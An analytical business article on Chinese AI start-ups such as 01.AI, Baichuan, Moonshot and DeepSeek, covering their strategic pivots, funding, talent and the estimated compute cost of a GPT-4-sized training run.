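On 2 January 2025, 01.AI announced that most of its pre-training and infrastructure staff would move to Alibaba, according to Huxiu's *01.AI's Third-Anniversary Internal Speech* (2026). So the reports that 01.AI stopped pursuing the largest models are correct. Lee denied rumours that he was selling assets to Alibaba's cloud business, according to *Yi (01.AI)*, an online reference entry from systems-analysis.ru. Moving staff does not contradict that denial. At the worst point of the transition, a third of the desks were empty, and many employees doubted the new strategy.

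Lee explained the decision in an interview with Song (2026), *A Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee*. He called base models a war of resources that would end with a few companies, and said he had asked how much money it would take to come first and how likely that was. He has also attributed the change to the "DeepSeek moment", as Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026) reports. But DeepSeek released R1, the model behind that moment, on 20 January, 18 days after 01.AI's announcement, so R1 could only have confirmed a decision he had already made. DeepSeek's earlier models, which were already known for their low cost, may have influenced him.

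01.AI now adapts open models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM for business customers. Its main product, "Boss AI", brings together an organisation's scattered data so that managers can query it directly. Lee calls the company the "Palantir of China", after the American data-software firm, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. Lee does much of the selling himself and says he met about a hundred chief executives in a year. He has also joined Kazakhstan's AI council and set up a joint venture with the conglomerate CP Group that uses AI on poultry farms. About half of 01.AI's revenue comes from outside China, and it has about 240 employees, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *01.AI Plans Hong Kong Listing Next Year*.

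Lee reported that revenue grew from more than 100 million yuan in 2024 to an audited 250 million yuan, about US$35 million, in 2025. Orders rose from 500 million yuan in 2025 to more than 1.5 billion by May 2026, and he hoped to break even in 2026. However, orders take time to become revenue, and revenue in 2025 was half the value of that year's orders.

A commentary in Huxiu's *Kai-Fu Lee Tells a New Story for 01.AI* (2026) criticizes Lee for giving most of the company's models and infrastructure to Alibaba before its applications had succeeded, when he had presented the combination of all three as 01.AI's protection against competitors. It also argues that customers buy because they trust Lee personally, and that work tailored to each client is slow to bring in money and hard to repeat. This second criticism matters more for the company's future. It could be answered with evidence of repeat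 customers or of sales made without Lee, but not with the published order figures.

Lee plans to list 01.AI in Hong Kong in 2027 and is dismantling its offshore ownership structure to prepare, according to The Standard's *Lee Kai-fu's AI unicorn eyes HK IPO next year*. In September 2026 the company closed its public service for trying and renting models. In late October it agreed to move its headquarters to Hangzhou's Linping district in return for several hundred million yuan from state-backed investors, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026).

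### Baichuan turns to medicine

Baichuan had more money and apparently a stronger reason to continue. Investors had valued it at about 20 billion yuan, or US$2.8 billion, in the Series A. A former employee told TMTPost that its revenue from renting out models passed 100 million yuan in 2024, with banks and other financial companies as important customers, although this did not cover training costs.

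In March 2025 DoNews reported that Baichuan was abandoning its general business customers to focus entirely on medicine, and was no longer training new general models. Wang Xiaochuan confirmed the change in a letter to all staff in April. Nearly all his co-founders objected, according to TMTPost, but he had a veto. The company shrank to fewer than 300 people. Ru Liyun, a former Sogou executive and the last co-founder remaining besides Wang, had left by July 2026.

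Wang says his mistake was to pursue general models, medicine and commercial work at the same time, which was more than the company could handle at first. He also said in May 2026 that staying in the race to build general models would not have made him less anxious, even if it had led to a successful listing. His earlier investments show a long-standing interest in medicine.

Former employees call Wang too conservative. Ru had wanted Baichuan to concentrate on programming, which became the first large commercial use of AI agents. TMTPost argues that Wang missed that opportunity. It also argues that hospitals will choose whichever company has the strongest underlying model, so medical expertise offers little protection against competitors.

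The first argument relies heavily on hindsight and unnamed sources. Baichuan 2's weakest results in 2023 had been in programming, and its results in medicine were more promising. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 61.6 per cent on questions from China's medical licensing exam, compared with 52.9 for GPT-3.5, but on the American exam it scored 40.4 to GPT-3.5's 53.8.

There is also some evidence against the second argument. In June 2026 Baichuan and researchers at Tsinghua released a medical model called M4. It scored 68.6 on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical ability, more than ten points ahead of GPT-5.5, according to Yang Liang's *Baichuan Releases New Medical Model M4* (2026), so a specialist could still beat a leading general model of the time. M4's advantage in accuracy was much smaller, with factual errors in 3.3 per cent of cases compared with 3.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. In January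 Baichuan had announced a rate of 2.6 per cent for M4's predecessor, so either the test changed or the new model was slightly less reliable.

Test scores do not prove that hospitals will pay. By July 2026 Baichuan was trying out M4 in cancer care and paediatrics with national hospitals in Beijing, according to Yicai's *Baichuan Shows M4's Specialist Abilities* (2026). In January, the newspaper that published Ke (2026) had reported in *Baichuan Releases M4* that Wang also intended to expand abroad and take the company public.

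### What the founders said about AGI

Lee has written far more about the effects of AI than either Wang. He has published two best-selling books on the subject, and Vice reports that he has repeatedly warned of economic and social upheaval, including in a 2017 article that predicted a greater concentration of wealth. In a 2026 speech to staff, he still presented AGI that benefits everyone as 01.AI's ultimate vision, even though the company no longer trains the largest models.

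Wang Xiaochuan's reported remarks are mostly about competition and medicine. Baichuan's published safety work concerns harmful answers, as does 01.AI's. Ten experts at Baichuan directed fifty outside workers, who produced 200,000 prompts designed to provoke such answers, and the company used the prompts in training. On Baichuan's own safety test, its larger chat model then scored 97.5 per cent and Meta's equivalent scored 92.3 per cent. Nearly all of that difference came from one category, "sensitive topics", where Baichuan's model scored 87.1 per cent and Meta's scored 53.4 per cent.

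## What did the venture show about founders, capital, talent and compute?

Light Year Beyond, Baichuan and 01.AI dropped out of the race to build a leading general model, while Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Zhipu (Z.ai) and DeepSeek stayed in it. Commentators drew conclusions from Wang Huiwen's venture about founders, capital, talent and compute, and these companies' records can be used to check them.

### Dependence on a famous founder

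In July 2023, Li called Meituan's purchase of Light Year Beyond a bailout, implying that a famous founder can raise money quickly but leaves the company dependent on one person. Wang did raise about US$284 million without a model, and when he left there was apparently nobody to run the company. He had announced two co-founders in March, but there is no record of either trying to take over.

The consultancy Momentum Works took a kinder view at the time and called the sale a "graceful exit" that showed other contenders they could stop too. A year later Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said that Wang "bore all the losses himself" so that others could leave unharmed. He was speaking to Waves, a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Meituan's filing records no cost for Wang's own shares, so the size of his loss is unknown.

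The four companies that carried on had founders closer to the research:

| Company | Founder or founders | Start | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, machine-learning researcher | 2023 | Valued at US$50 billion in September, preparing to list in Hong Kong |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, formerly of SenseTime | 2021 | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Zhipu | Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, Tsinghua professors | 2019 | Listed in Hong Kong, worth US$66 billion in September |
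| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, hedge-fund founder | 2023, after AI work at the fund from 2019 | Valued at about US$74 billion in September |

The September values come from China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) and are a rough guide at best. Zhipu and MiniMax shares each rose more than 18 per cent on 27 November, according to National Business Daily's *Hong Kong's Two Chinese Model Makers Rise Together* (2026), and both had fallen more than 10 per cent in a single day in June.

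Yang earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019. His company's Kimi K3 model appeared to be catching up with the best American systems when it came out in July 2026, according to *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* (O'Brien, 2026). Zhipu grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory that dates from 1996, and many of the researchers behind its successive models came from there, according to Tech Buzz China. Liang studied AI at Zhejiang University and, according to Waves, still spends his days reading papers and writing code. Wang, by contrast, admitted in February 2023 that he did not yet understand the technology.

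Seven companies are too few to show that researchers make better founders of model companies. Two of the seven, Light Year Beyond and Baichuan, had founders who made their names in consumer internet businesses, and both are among the three that dropped out. If a founder's background made no difference, that would still happen by chance one time in seven. Illness has nothing to do with a founder's qualifications, and leaving out Light Year Beyond for that reason raises the chance to one in three. Sorting the founders into researchers and internet entrepreneurs is also debatable. Liang made his name in finance, and Kai-Fu Lee, who has a doctorate in speech recognition, still gave up pre-training.

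The effect of founders' backgrounds is also hard to separate from timing. Zhipu and MiniMax began before ChatGPT, and Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, had been buying chips for years. Moonshot is the fairest comparison because it started in the same year as Light Year Beyond, but that comparison has only one company on each side. Analysts in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* similarly consider Liang's company too unusual to support a general pattern.

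The successful companies may depend on their founders just as heavily. None of the four has had to replace its founder four months after starting, so their success does not show that they could have survived doing so. Zhipu would probably have had the best chance, because its researchers had worked together before the company existed. Light Year Beyond had no such group except at OneFlow, which it had only just bought into.

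### Too much money, or too little patience?

In June 2023 Grant Pan, chief financial officer of the wealth manager Noah Holdings, told Bloomberg that investors were "chasing the concept" while the commercial uses were still unclear. Pan was well placed to judge because, as Stars and Stripes noted when it carried the article, a Noah subsidiary had invested in funds run by HongShan, which backed Light Year Beyond, and ZhenFund, which Wang had reportedly lined up as a backer. In the same article Wayne Shiong, a partner at China Growth Capital, made the opposite complaint, asking why people would not "invest in the longer-term and dream big".

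Preqin's figures give Shiong some support. In the year to mid-June 2023, AI investment totalled US$26.6 billion in the United States and US$4 billion in China. But the number of Chinese venture deals was more than two-thirds of the American total of about 447, up from about half over the previous two years. If the investment totals and deal counts cover the same transactions, the average American deal was worth about US$60 million and the average Chinese one at most US$13 million. Chinese investors were making many small investments. Light Year Beyond was a conspicuous exception, raising more than twenty times the Chinese average.

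Pan's criticism fits Light Year Beyond better than it fits the market as a whole. HongShan had no product to assess when it invested. Investors were much less keen on research without a famous name attached. In May 2023 Liang told Yu Lili that venture capitalists wanted to see products and sell their stakes quickly, which made it hard to finance a company that put research first. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek instead.

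DeepSeek's first outside funding round came three years later, in mid-2026. It raised 50 billion yuan, 40 per cent of it from Liang himself, according to Momentum Works. His share alone was nearly ten times the price Meituan paid for Light Year Beyond. A second round followed, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* lists Tencent, the battery maker CATL and China Mobile among the investors.

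Patient investors in Moonshot have also gained, at least on paper. Its valuation rose from US$4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to US$30 billion in June 2026, Li Yutong (2026) reported in *Kimi's Valuation Soars to US$30 Billion*. In July it raised US$3.5 billion at US$35 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. HongShan and Meituan, which were on opposite sides of the Light Year Beyond sale, both own shares in Moonshot.

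Pan's doubt still partly applies, though. By April 2026 Moonshot's annualized sales were a little over US$200 million, and a month later investors valued the company at more than US$20 billion, about a hundred times as much. They were still paying mainly for what they expected it to become, although unlike in 2023 they could try the models first.

Wang's company spent hardly any of the money it raised, so none of this settles whether he had raised enough. People in the industry also disagreed about how much was enough. Yu Lili's article put the cost of getting started at 50 million yuan, about US$7 million, plus 10 million yuan for each training run. In the interview that followed, the questioner assumed that a company needed US$300 million to enter the field, more than forty times the article's starting figure.

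Both figures could be right for different ambitions. Baichuan released its first model on US$50 million of seed money, so Wang certainly had enough for a model of that kind. To stay near the front, though, he would have had to raise money again, probably several times, and keep investors' confidence in him until he had a model to show them. At the end of 2025 Moonshot held more than 10 billion yuan in cash, about five times what Meituan paid for Light Year Beyond, and Yang still wanted to spend more aggressively on chips.

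### Can money assemble a team?

Wang had said in April 2023 that talent mattered more than capital, and he sought it by offering researchers equity and buying into a company that already had engineers. The most pointed criticism of this approach is a blog post written after the venture collapsed, *Scoffing at a Certain Company 0.3 Parsecs Away*. The post does not name the company, but 0.3 parsecs is about one light year. It says the company reduced OpenAI's success to chips, a software team, top algorithm researchers and a lot of data, and overlooked the culture that OpenAI had built during years of unfashionable research.

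The author had applied to the company and been told he was "not outstanding enough", so he is hardly neutral, and he admits that some of the post is guesswork. His claim that the company was buying chips frantically is hard to reconcile with the money it had left in the bank. He also mocks the company for supposedly making its algorithm engineers prepare data themselves. DeepSeek does this on purpose, if a leaked transcript of Liang's 2026 meeting with investors is genuine. In the transcript, which Momentum Works translated and Liang has not confirmed, he says that half of his core researchers are labelling data. The author's point about culture is better, and OneFlow is a good test of it.

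OneFlow's skill at keeping many chips busy was worth a lot of money. Raising a chip's useful work from 30 to 40 per cent of its maximum speed cuts the chip-hours needed for the same training run by a quarter. A good framework team also finds faults sooner and loses less work when a machine fails.

OneFlow's engineers could not supply all the other skills needed to develop a model, such as deciding what text it should learn from, testing changes to its design, and teaching it to answer questions well after pre-training. Experience with frameworks helps engineers run those experiments, but doesn't help them much in choosing which ones to run. DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, used a new design that needed only 5 to 13 per cent of the memory of the usual one. Liang told Waves that the design began as one young researcher's idea and that a team then spent months making it work. Light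 Year Beyond was independent for only four and a half months, barely long enough for one such project.

DeepSeek's hiring also casts doubt on the idea that a leading team must consist of established names. Some Chinese investors thought the right people might be found only in places like OpenAI and Facebook's AI lab. Liang said in 2023 that this made sense for short-term goals, but that ability and enthusiasm mattered more in the long run. His core technical staff were mostly new graduates or people a year or two out of university. By his account, nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas.

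Meituan later built the team behind its LongCat models in a similar way. Li Su (2026), in GeekPark's *Behind a Trillion-Parameter Model on Chinese Chips, Meituan's Resolve on AI Talent*, reports that the first members came from Meituan's own core technical staff, and that one campus recruit became a leader of pre-training within about two and a half years of graduating. The article also advertises Meituan's recruitment programme, so its praise of the team's working methods deserves some caution. But both companies gave inexperienced people chips, time and freedom to fail, which Wang's company never had the chance to do.

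Wang used equity and the OneFlow purchase to gather about 70 people in only a few months. They never released a model together, so it is unknown whether they could have become a leading team. The purchase also gave the company a weak hold on Yuan Jinhui, the person it most needed, who kept his majority stake in OneFlow and later started another company.

In the leaked transcript, Liang calls the shortage of AI talent a passing phase and says that industries train enough people within two or three years. If so, Wang was right that talent was scarce in the spring of 2023, when few people in China had trained a large model, but a patient company could have waited for the shortage to ease. Wang instead tried to hire everyone at once, when experienced people were hardest to find.

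### What a GPT-4-sized run would have cost

OpenAI has never published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, the model it released in March 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second for this kind of work, and a realistic assumption for a very large cluster is that its chips average 40 per cent of that. One run then takes

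$$\frac{2.1 \times 10^{25}}{312 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 3600} \approx 47 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

where 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. At the 7 to 8 yuan an hour that Lan Zhenzhong quoted to Bloomberg, the bill comes to between 330 and 370 million yuan. The middle of that range, 350 million, is about a sixth of what Meituan paid for Light Year Beyond.

The efficiency figure is the easiest assumption to dispute. Baichuan's reported training speed works out at more than half of the chips' maximum, but it used only 1,024 chips. Larger clusters usually lose more time to communication between chips. At 30 per cent efficiency, the cost of the run rises to about 470 million yuan.

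Liang estimated in July 2024 that even the best Chinese teams needed about four times as much computation as the world's leaders for the same result. Weaker model design and training doubled the requirement, and weaker data doubled it again. Applying his estimate to this example makes a bigger correction, raising the bill to 1.4 billion yuan, or two-thirds of the sale price, before any salaries or failed experiments. Wang could have afforded one attempt at GPT-4 by a typical Chinese team, but probably not two.

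Obtaining the chips would have been harder than paying for them, because Lan's price was for a single A100 and a large training run needs thousands in one place. A run of 47 million chip-hours would take about six and a half months on 10,000 chips and more than five years on a cluster the size of Baichuan's. To finish within the 136 days that Light Year Beyond was independent, Wang would have needed about 14,000 A100s from the first day.

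Yu Lili cites a report by the business outlet Caijing Eleven that at most five Chinese companies owned more than 10,000 graphics processors, and that the shortage at cloud suppliers was the most direct limit on generative AI in the country. Lan trained his models on fewer than 1,000 and ran the finished models on domestic cloud services. Tencent executives argued that a company could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. This works up to a point, but it worsens the shortage, and each extra chip has to exchange data with the others over the slowed links.

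High-Flyer avoided the problem by buying early. In 2021, before Washington restricted A100s, it started building a computing centre with some 10,000 of them, at a cost of about 1 billion yuan. That is 100,000 yuan a chip, including the rest of the centre, or about the cost of renting one for a year and a half at Lan's price. Wang could have paid for two such centres, but the chips were not for sale. By 2023 he would have had to compete with Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent for the slower export versions. Fortune (2025) called High-Flyer's early purchases critical to DeepSeek's later success. Liang said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were a problem for his company, but that money never had been.

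Meituan eventually trained its LongCat-2.0 model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips. But it only began using Chinese chips on a large scale in 2024, and the model did not come out until June 2026. A start-up with investors waiting for its first model could hardly have done the same in 2023.

Even the best-funded start-ups still run short of compute. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers on 20 July 2026, three days after launching Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The company was about to close its US$3.5 billion funding round.
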